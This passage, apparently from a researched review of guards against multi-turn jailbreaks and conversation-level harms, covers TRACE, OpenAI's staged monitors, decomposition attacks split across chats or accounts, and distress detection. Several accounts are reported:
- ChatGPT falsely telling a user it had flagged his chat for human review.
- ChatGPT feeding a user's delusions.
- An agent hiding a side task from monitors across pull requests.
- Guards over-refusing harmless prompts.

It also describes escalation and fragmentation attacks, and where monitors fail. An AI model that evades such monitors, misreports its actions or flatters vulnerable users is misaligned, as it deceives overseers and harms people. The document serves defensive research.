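The most useful comparison is between STREAM and the same model before training, which achieved very little. Llama Guard's result is harder to interpret because its warning was only the name of a harm category. In normal use, Llama Guard would have blocked the message.

The paper's headline figure, a 51.2% relative reduction in attack success, applies only to GPT-4.1. The reductions for the other two models are about 30%. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between attacks. On GPT-4.1, STREAM cut the success rate of Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, from 88% to 18%. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack together, still succeeded 90% of the time.

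STREAM also lowered GPT-4.1's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%. The system changes a prompt only when the moderator raises an alert, so most of that loss probably comes from warnings attached to harmless exam questions. Kuo and colleagues don't report how often the moderator raises an alert in harmless conversations.

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar moderator for conversations that include images. The moderator gives the chat model a guess at the user's real aim and a matching safety rule. This made most of the tested models safer, but some then refused too often.

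### TRACE: two readings of one conversation

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, moves the assessment into the chat model. Before every answer, the model writes a block of text that the user doesn't see. It first lists any manipulation cues, of eleven possible kinds, and the turns where they appear. The kinds include gradual escalation, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, and using research as an excuse for a suspicious request.

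The model then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for an adversarial one. It rates the plausibility of each reading independently, from 1 to 10, so it can distinguish a conversation in which both are plausible from one with little evidence either way. Finally, it scores the conversation from 1 to 5, which determines what it does next.

| Score | State of the conversation | Action |
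|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but a normal answer to this message would be safe | Answer cautiously |
| 4 | A disguised request that needs a harmful answer | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline |

In one published example, a user asks for help with a school project on cleaning products, then asks how companies market such products to children. The model answers. In the fourth message, which could be about sweets if read alone, the user asks for an advert that sells a product to children by its "yummy" scent. The model rates the harmless reading 4 and the adversarial reading 7, and declines.

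The cautious answer is the most interesting option against fragmentation attacks, in which every piece looks acceptable. The model can discuss the topic in general terms and leave out the details that would make the piece useful, without accusing the user.

### Training in two stages

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model. They used five automated methods to produce 4,000 attack conversations, then added 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments that served as correct answers.

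In the first stage, the model learned to imitate about 12,500 examples of an assessment followed by a reply. The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 5,700. The model wrote eight responses to each, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

*R* = 0.3 · *R*(score) + 0.5 · *R*(behaviour) + 0.2 · *R*(cues)

The first part compares the model's 1-to-5 score with the correct score and penalizes missed dangers more than false alarms.

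| Error in the score | *R*(score) |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| One point too high (false alarm) | −0.2 |
| One point too low (missed danger) | −0.4 |
| Two or more points in either direction | −1 |

This asymmetry is small, since the two one-point errors differ by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 after weighting. The behaviour part affects the total far more, and it is symmetric. Refusing a harmless request instead of answering it fully can lower the total by 0.8, and so can fully answering a harmful request instead of refusing.

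The researchers also trained a version with a simpler behaviour reward, based mainly on how harmful the reply was, and left the sensitive but harmless dialogues out of the second stage. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 20.8% with the full design to 0.8%, but refusals of harmless prompts in one test rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a low attack success rate means little unless refusals are measured too.

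### Seven multi-turn attacks

The main comparison uses 120 harmful tasks held out of training, and each attack could try a task several times. Five of the seven attack methods had also produced TRACE's training conversations, so the table averages the published rates separately for those five and for the two new methods. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the model answered in full, averaged over two test sets.

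| Defence | Five attacks used in TRACE's training | Two new attacks | All seven | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 64.6% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, given the whole dialogue | 64.7% | 31.2% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF | 49.6% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 30.4% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 48.3% | 33.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
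| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first stage only | 27.8% | 32.1% | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE | 12.5% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Only two of these defences, Llama Guard and NBF, are separate guards. NBF is a learned filter that tracks where the dialogue is heading. Self-Reminder is just an instruction to the chat model to consider the whole conversation. Despite their names, X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard are chat models retrained on multi-turn attacks. STAIR is a chat model that learned to reason about safety, but only from single prompts.

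Of the alternatives to TRACE, STAIR resisted attacks best, largely because it refused so many prompts, including harmless ones such as "where can I score decent sushi for free?" TRACE's strongest result is that it let through less than half as many attacks as STAIR while answering as many harmless prompts as the original model.

TRACE's resistance to unfamiliar attacks is less impressive. It beat STAIR by five tasks out of 120 on one of the two new attacks and by one task on the other, though it also answers far more harmless prompts than STAIR does. The version of TRACE with only the first stage of training did slightly worse on the new attacks than Llama Guard, which needs no change to the chat model.

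The researchers also estimate the attacker's effort per success by dividing the average effort per task by the attack success rate. TRACE multiplies this effort by 3.1 for one attack and by 122 for another. The second figure is fragile because it is based on only two successes in 120 tasks (a 1.7% success rate), and one more success would have lowered it by about a third.

The reasoning also takes time. The table gives the average number of hidden tokens per turn.

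| Input | TRACE | STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 251 | 594 |
| Harmless but sensitive single prompts | 348 | 499 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 521 | 660 |

Most traffic is harmless, so the first row matters most for total compute and delay. At 160 tokens per second, 251 tokens would delay every answer by about 1.6 seconds. TRACE sensibly uses more tokens on suspicious conversations.

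### Does a guard have to learn to use the history?

In the seven-attack comparison, Llama Guard 3 still judged only the latest reply, but was instructed to consider the whole dialogue. This lowered X-Teaming's success rate only from 90.8% to 89.2%, which suggests that giving a message-level guard the history isn't enough unless the guard has been trained to use it. STREAM's result supports this, since the same small model became useful only after training.

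The Llama Guard result is weaker support than it looks. The researchers didn't run the guard without the history, so the comparison can't show what the history added. An attack counted as successful only when a judge found harm in the chat model's reply, so an accurate guard could have caught it from the reply alone. Llama Guard 3 may be poor at judging these replies. It did much better against one of the new attacks, cutting that attack's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, not far from TRACE's 20.0%.

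It is also only one guard, and an old one. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on GPT-4o against five multi-turn attacks. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average.

| Guard | Type | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Message-level | 40.4% |
| WildGuard | Message-level | 46.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Message-level | 48.1% |
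| NBF | Tracks the conversation | 50.2% |
| TCA | Tracks the conversation | 54.2% |

All three message-level guards did better than the two detectors built for multi-turn attacks. Gong and colleagues don't give false-positive rates for these guards, so part of Qwen3Guard's lead could come from a stricter threshold. But the ranking suggests that how well a guard recognises harm can matter more than whether it tracks the conversation.

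Training may not be necessary. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts. With three separate prompts, a language model rates the current message, looks for escalation in the history, and judges whether the chat model's last reply could help someone do harm. A formula combines the answers. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 86.7% to 1.6%. Without the history prompt, the rate was 26.1%.

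This approach adds a delay of 15 to 22 seconds per turn, which would be too long for an ordinary chatbot. Still, the result suggests that a guard needs either training on what to look for in the history, or detailed instructions and enough time to reason.

Ma and colleagues also shuffled the earlier turns before the history check, which raised the success rate of a different attack on the same model only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In this test, the content of the earlier turns mattered much more than their order, although *SpecGuard* criticises message-level guards for ignoring the order.

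### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

TRACE's good results on harmless prompts come from single-message tests. The model also flagged almost no manipulation cues in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects are more difficult. For example, a nurse's increasingly specific questions about overdoses look a lot like gradual escalation. The training data included conversations of roughly this kind, but the published refusal tests did not.

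*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives some reason to expect problems. It tested chat models on 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, and refusals became more common as the conversations went on, which a single-prompt test can't detect.

A wrongly refused user will also usually try again. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examines whether models become helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose over several turns. TRACE, by contrast, instructs the model to treat repeated rewording after refusals as strong evidence of an attack, even if the latest message is milder. This is reasonable advice because attackers do reword refused requests, but so do people whose first question was badly phrased.

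THRD is stricter still, since after one refusal it refuses every later message in the conversation. In a single-message test, it refused 18.8% of the harmless prompts, against 16.0% for the unguarded model. That test understates the effect of wrong refusals, because in a real conversation each one would also block every later answer.

### A guard or better refusal training?

TRACE trains a chat model to refuse more accurately, with a written explanation that an operator could log or use to alert a reviewer. It has no separate classifier, so it is not a runtime guard in the sense used here. STREAM is closer to a guard because its moderator is a separate model and works with chat models available only through an API, but it relies on the chat model to act on the moderator's warning.

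Only someone who can retrain the chat model can add TRACE. So far the researchers have tested it on two models, both with 8 billion parameters. On the second, Qwen3-8B, it cut the average attack success rate from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the method isn't specific to Llama. Larger models that already reason before they answer might gain less.

Using one model to both assess the conversation and answer it also removes the independent second layer that a separate guard provides. If TRACE mistakes a disguised request for fiction, that error affects both the assessment and the answer. *TRACE* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the format of the assessment could also try to manipulate it directly. Fixing a weakness in this design means retraining the chat model.

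Models may also judge their own actions leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models rate an action as safer when it is attributed to them than when it is not. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. TRACE partly avoids this bias by assessing the dialogue before it writes the answer. But it must also assess the model's own earlier replies, including whether they have already drifted towards harm.

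TRACE doesn't check the finished answer, so nothing in it blocks the answer if the model wrongly decides to give one. An operator could add a separate exchange classifier after it, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

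## OpenAI's staged monitors and tasks split across messages, chats or accounts

TRACE builds the safety judgement into the chat model, whereas OpenAI leaves it to separate programs that run in stages. OpenAI also reviews account activity over time. The company began with biology in 2025 and has since extended the system to chemistry and cybersecurity.

### A topic check, then a policy check

OpenAI (2025) introduced two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on April 16, with a monitor for risky questions about biology. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. But the test did not cover users who reworded a blocked question and tried again, as someone planning serious harm almost certainly would.

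OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from July, describes a two-stage version. The first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, the text goes to a reasoning model, which decides where it falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats:

- **Weaponisation** is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** is help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent. A vaccine laboratory might need it too.
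- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that would not let anyone run an experiment.

A school question about how vaccines work should therefore trigger the first stage and pass the second. The first stage's topic check is easier than the jailbreak check in Anthropic's cascade, because an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intention. Both stages run several times in each turn, on the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output.

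| Stage | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text resembling real traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Attacks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline cases |

The low precision of the first stage matters little, because a flag there blocks nothing. At the second stage, about a third of the monitor's flags in this test were on text it should have passed. OpenAI says it accepts lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges. It also chose hard test cases, so ordinary users are probably wrongly flagged less often than this test suggests.

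### The system in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the system as of September. Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity, and it had more layers of safeguards than ChatGPT agent did.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifiers | Messages in every conversation, and the chat model's activations | Pass content to the safety reasoner |
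| Safety reasoner | Content that any topic classifier has flagged | Block a response |
| Activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses | Activations while the model writes | Pause the reply until another check decides |
| Account review | Signals from an account's behaviour | Restrict, suspend or ban the account |

The third layer is a sensible way to handle false alarms from streaming guards. When the activations look dangerous, the system stops showing new text and runs a separate check on the content. If the check finds no harm, the reply continues, so a false alarm only makes the user wait briefly.

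The safety reasoner assigns "a particular generated response" to a category of threat, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation the reasoner reads. For accounts that look risky, the company gives its monitors more context and makes the chat model refuse more. Presumably the monitors read less in ordinary use, probably to save time and computation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers an earlier family of models with the same two-stage design. The table gives the combined recall of the two stages.

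| What the system checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated text | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The test consists of difficult cases, so it doesn't mean that one in five cyberattack requests gets through in practice. The more interesting result is how little the two checks add to each other in cybersecurity. Suppose "overall" counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks missed cases independently, they would together catch:

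Biology: 1 − 0.123 × 0.103 = 98.7%

Cybersecurity: 1 − 0.251 × 0.202 = 94.9%

The actual figure for cybersecurity is 80.6%, less than a point above what the check on generated text achieves alone. Nearly every case that gets past that check also gets past the check on prompts. This may be because defensive and offensive security work can look alike in both the question and the answer. OpenAI tries to reduce this kind of overlap elsewhere by training the chat model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

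OpenAI publishes no false-positive rate with these figures, so a recall of 80.6% could come from an accurate guard or from one that also flags many harmless messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats recall at a chosen false-positive rate as a key measure for this kind of monitor.

In an outside test limited to biology, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test counts the model's own refusals along with the guards' blocks, so it can't show which of them changed.

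The best evidence that the guards add protection comes from a jailbreak OpenAI found by automated search. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%, so trained refusals did essentially nothing against this attack. With blocking on, the rate fell to 10.0%, and then to zero after OpenAI added further protections.

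That is a single attack, and OpenAI had a chance to fix its guards against it. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI worked to block the reported attacks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

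### When no single chat shows the purpose

Fragmentation attacks, also called decomposition attacks, can span several messages, chats or accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a chatbot for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

OpenAI has come to take the problem more seriously. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recognised that users might combine harmless information from several sessions, but it rated the risk as low. Its evidence was two hour-long quizzes on making biological weapons, taken by people without a background in biology. They averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other.

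This is weak evidence about divided tasks. In the same card, OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use, which a quiz with a 60-minute limit can't reproduce. The quiz also measures how much the agent helped, not whether the monitors would notice a task spread over many sessions.

By September 2026, OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity included steps combined "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools." OpenAI had already released the GPT-5.6 models with automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. The published recall is for the two-stage monitor, so it doesn't show how well these wider systems work.

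Distillation is an extreme case of this problem because every answer can be harmless on its own and only the collection harmful. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may also pick up skills useful for attacks. The company therefore combines classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities.

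### Defences that remember

The simplest defence works within one chat. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which assess all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) cites their work as evidence that moderating prompts one by one can miss risk that builds up over a conversation.

It is less clear whether a monitor needs to track suspicion over time or just needs more text. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, simply giving a general guard the transcript worked very well. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught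 it. The results probably differ partly because the last message in Mishra and colleagues' fragmentation attacks asked the model to put the pieces together, which gave the guards something to recognise.

When a task is split across separate chats, no single transcript contains all of it, so a monitor has to match each new request with the earlier ones that belong to the same task. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

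*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* describes a retrieval-based defence that searches a bank of earlier queries for ones related to a new request, then classifies them together. The search is designed to match requests by their underlying aim, because two parts of one task may share few words. The classifier then reads a few relevant requests instead of a user's full history. If the search misses the other parts of the task, the classifier does no better than a message-level guard.

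*Magnet* (2026) found in experiments that detection within single sessions fails because the harmful goal isn't visible in any of them. It recommends tracking which capabilities a user has built up with the model's help, and assessing the user's intent separately. That way, seeming innocent doesn't lower a user's score. But a security student and a criminal could build up much the same capability from the same questions, so a provider would still need some other way to tell them apart.

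*Magnet* also found that compressing a history into a single dimension works poorly, because irrelevant material can obscure the signal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep only a running risk score for each user and discard the text.

Splitting a task across several accounts makes it harder still to detect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adapts a defence that groups similar transcripts from different accounts and passes suspicious groups on for closer review. It then compares two cases in which the visible messages are identical. In one, the accounts belong to people who pool their answers, and in the other, they belong to independent users. A monitor that sees only the messages has to give both groups the same verdict, so it will either miss the coalition or flag strangers who happened to ask related questions. To distinguish them, it needs evidence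 from outside the chats about who controls the accounts.

Tests of these defences also need harmful tasks that a weak model can't do by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* argues that otherwise the test can't show how much the guarded model contributed. A defence could block every request to the guarded model, and an attacker could still complete the task with the weak one.

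### From a flagged chat to a banned account

OpenAI handles split tasks largely through account-level enforcement, acting on the user instead of the message. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes for human review. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, remove some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In 2025 it also described measures against banned users who return with new accounts, and said it might notify the police in extreme cases.

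OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. Every tester active on those days reached the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but the testers were working hard to get forbidden information, and someone who asks one mild question a week would be much harder to spot. The trial also did not measure how often the process bans innocent users.

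When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share one OpenAI account. The business can attach a safety identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the others. The identifier is optional, and its reliability depends on how well the business knows who its users are.

Account review is also slower than blocking, so a user who splits a task into five requests will already have the answers by the time a reviewer connects them. This delay may be tolerable for biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months. Fast blocking matters more in cybersecurity. In a supervised test with few instructions, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. A ban a few days later would come too late to stop someone who had got that far.

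### What the wider view costs

A guard that judges single messages can discard each one afterwards. To judge behaviour across chats, the provider has to store the text, a summary or a score. Each option has a drawback. Storing text exposes everyone's conversations, most of them harmless, to leaks and curious staff. A score reveals much less, but a reviewer can't check whether it is fair, and *Magnet*'s results suggest that scores may not work well either.

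Some OpenAI customers have Zero Data Retention, under which the company promises not to keep their data. OpenAI says this limits a different monitor, which watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Because OpenAI honours the promise, it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some API requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the system can check them one at a time but can't join them into a full sequence or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor would face the same obstacle, because it needs history that customers with Zero Data Retention have asked OpenAI not to keep.

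The other main drawback is mistaken bans. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. Requiring several flags before acting protects some users from mistaken bans far more than others. In this invented example, two innocent people each have 200 chats a year, and every chat has the same independent chance of a false flag.

| User | Chance of a false flag per chat | At least one flag in a year | At least three flags in a year |
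|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.05% | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| Virologist | 2% | 98% | 76% |

If one flag led to a ban, nearly one in ten ordinary users would lose their account each year. Requiring three flags would almost eliminate these bans, but about three quarters of the virologists would still reach that threshold. Their work triggers the false alarms, so they accumulate more flags the more they chat, and the pattern looks like persistent misuse.

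OpenAI's solution for such people is vetted access. Individuals can verify their identity and apply for the cybersecurity programme. The biology programme is for organisations, so it leaves out independent researchers and students whose universities haven't joined. OpenAI still monitors vetted users.

According to OpenAI, Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

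Users can sometimes recover from a mistaken block or pause in a single chat. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let people using ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. When Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a conversation, some products let the user read an explanation and decide whether to resume, but a conversation stopped through the API can't continue.

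OpenAI's published safeguards are less detailed for accounts. The account enforcement sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards don't state how long OpenAI keeps flagged conversations or how a banned user can appeal. Its general policies may cover both, but these details matter more as monitoring covers more of a user's activity. A user whose reply is blocked can see what they asked, while someone banned for a pattern across months of chats may not know which chats counted, and would need to know that to contest the ban.

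## Distress and grooming: harms that build over many messages

Banning an account makes sense when the user endangers others, but not when the user is the person at risk. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else, so a guard that simply ended the conversation could leave them more alone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. The exchange ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal.

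Harm can also build without any single message breaking a rule. It is kind to tell a lonely user "I'm always here for you", but if a chatbot says it every night while the user stops seeing friends, it makes the user more dependent on the chatbot. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which ordinary support such as validation or reassurance strengthens whatever makes the user vulnerable. A list of forbidden content, like the one Anthropic wrote for chemical weapons, is not much use here because it can't forbid comforting sentences.

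Signs of distress are rare in ordinary traffic, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

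NPR points out that 0.15% of 900 million users is 1.35 million people a week. But suppose a guard catches 90% of the messages with suicidal signs and flags only 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would correctly flag about 450 and wrongly flag about 1,000. If every flag ended the chat, most of the interrupted users would not have been in distress, and the others would lose the chat when they most needed help.

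### What OpenAI said about long chats

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, which fits the decline in trained refusals that Salmani and Lewis later measured.

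OpenAI's classifiers already blocked replies that went against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who weren't logged in. The company also said that some content still got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds to fix this, which doesn't require the classifier to read more of the conversation.

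A flag also has to lead to a useful response. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of chat between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to him. This suggests that a classifier could have detected the problem without any special method for long conversations, though it doesn't establish what OpenAI's systems did at the time.

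When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

### Responses other than blocking

OpenAI has since added several gentler responses. In autumn 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. This is rerouting, as with Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI's purpose is to give a distressed user a more careful answer.

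A later feature brings in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting in which an adult names someone whom OpenAI may alert. It works in stages:

1. An automated monitor detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
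4. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up, with no chat details or transcript.

This resembles a cascade with people as the second stage. A false alarm that the reviewers catch never reaches the contact, but the user has already learned that the system might tell someone. Some people may become less open, which would be a loss if ChatGPT is the only place where they talk about their distress. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts about acute distress. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer cases where someone posed an imminent threat to others.

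Warning signs in one chat sometimes matter only in a later one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A note exposes less than a stored transcript, and a person can check whether it is true, which isn't possible with a bare risk score. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A wrong note about suicidal intent could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in an unrelated conversation.

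In December 2025, Anthropic described a simpler approach, a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it fires, a banner appears with links to a helpline or other human support in the user's country, and the chat continues. According to the company's protocol, the banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. A novelist can ignore the banner, so Anthropic can let the classifier fire often.

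### What the published figures measure

Most published results concern the chat model's answers, not the detectors. The table shows how often Anthropic's models responded appropriately when Anthropic tested them without Claude.ai's usual system prompt.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Continuing a real chat that had already become concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
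| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on the single-message test, but the oldest and newest are 30 points apart in multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn test also has more requirements, such as offering resources without being overbearing, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

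OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. Its May 2026 update improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the evidence was spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. These gains are relative, and OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

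Neither company gives a recall or false-positive rate for its distress detector with these results, though OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Either rate would also depend on whose judgement counted as correct, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Even when a detector is right, the user can still get a poor answer. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service. Most of these replies did offer some route to human help.

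The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A guard that searches for harmful text would therefore miss most replies that fail to calm the situation, because their fault is an omission. Anthropic's banner can supply a missing helpline number whatever the model writes, but it can't calm the user.

Multi-turn conversations scored lower than single messages in this test too, at 68.5% against 74.2%. Rein and colleagues don't explain the difference, because their clinicians' labels for individual turns were too inconsistent to use. Nearly all of these conversations had just three user messages. They separately collected 20 deliberately difficult conversations with one Gemini model, each about 40 exchanges long. Of these, 18 contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that reinforced the user's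 problem. The labels cover whole conversations, so they can't be used to determine when the safeguards first failed.

### A clinical audit of exchanges and whole conversations

An audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which first appeared in February 2026, provides the best direct evidence on whether harms that build up over a conversation require a conversation-level guard. Its results support the need for such a guard less than might be expected.

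A language model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user, each combining one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky act or relying on the chatbot for closeness. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Judge models then rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

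The researchers scored each conversation in two ways. One judge read one exchange at a time, seeing only the user's message and the reply, and another read the whole conversation. The average of the exchange scores correlated with the conversation score at *r* = 0.87, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the conversations identically. For comparison, scores from two different judges that both read the whole conversation correlated at 0.91 on a closely related measure of overall risk. Scoring the exchanges separately captured most of what reading the whole conversation revealed about which conversations were worst.

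This counts against assuming that a conversation-level monitor always adds information. An exchange classifier with the right instructions, plus a simple average, might have picked out nearly the same conversations. But Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that they scored each exchange without its earlier context, so they can't tell how that context would change the reading of a particular reply. Testing this would mean scoring each exchange again with the earlier messages included. The exchange judge and the conversation judge were also different models, so the gap between 0.87 and 1 doesn't measure the value of context.

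There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.87 correlation. Some chatbots behaved much better than others throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and any reasonable method would rank its conversations as safe. A provider has to tell its own model's good conversations from its bad ones, and the correlation might be weaker there. The conversations were also short, and the simulated users pursued their aim throughout. In a chat that runs for months, a few worrying exchanges could barely change the average, as in Corll's example of a weighted average.

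Weilnhammer and colleagues still conclude that this harm is "largely invisible to the single-response content filters" now in use, which fits awkwardly with the correlation they report. Their conclusion is probably true of filters that check only for overt violations, but what those filters check for should change before how much of the conversation they process.

They suggest a guard that works turn by turn. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 on the ten-point scale, replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the same conversation, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed. It averaged about 0.4 points, which is small given that the replaced reply was the most concerning so far. Still, rewriting one reply lets the person keep talking. Such a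 guard would have to learn from noisy labels, because when two clinicians rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at only 0.41.

### Grooming in chat between people

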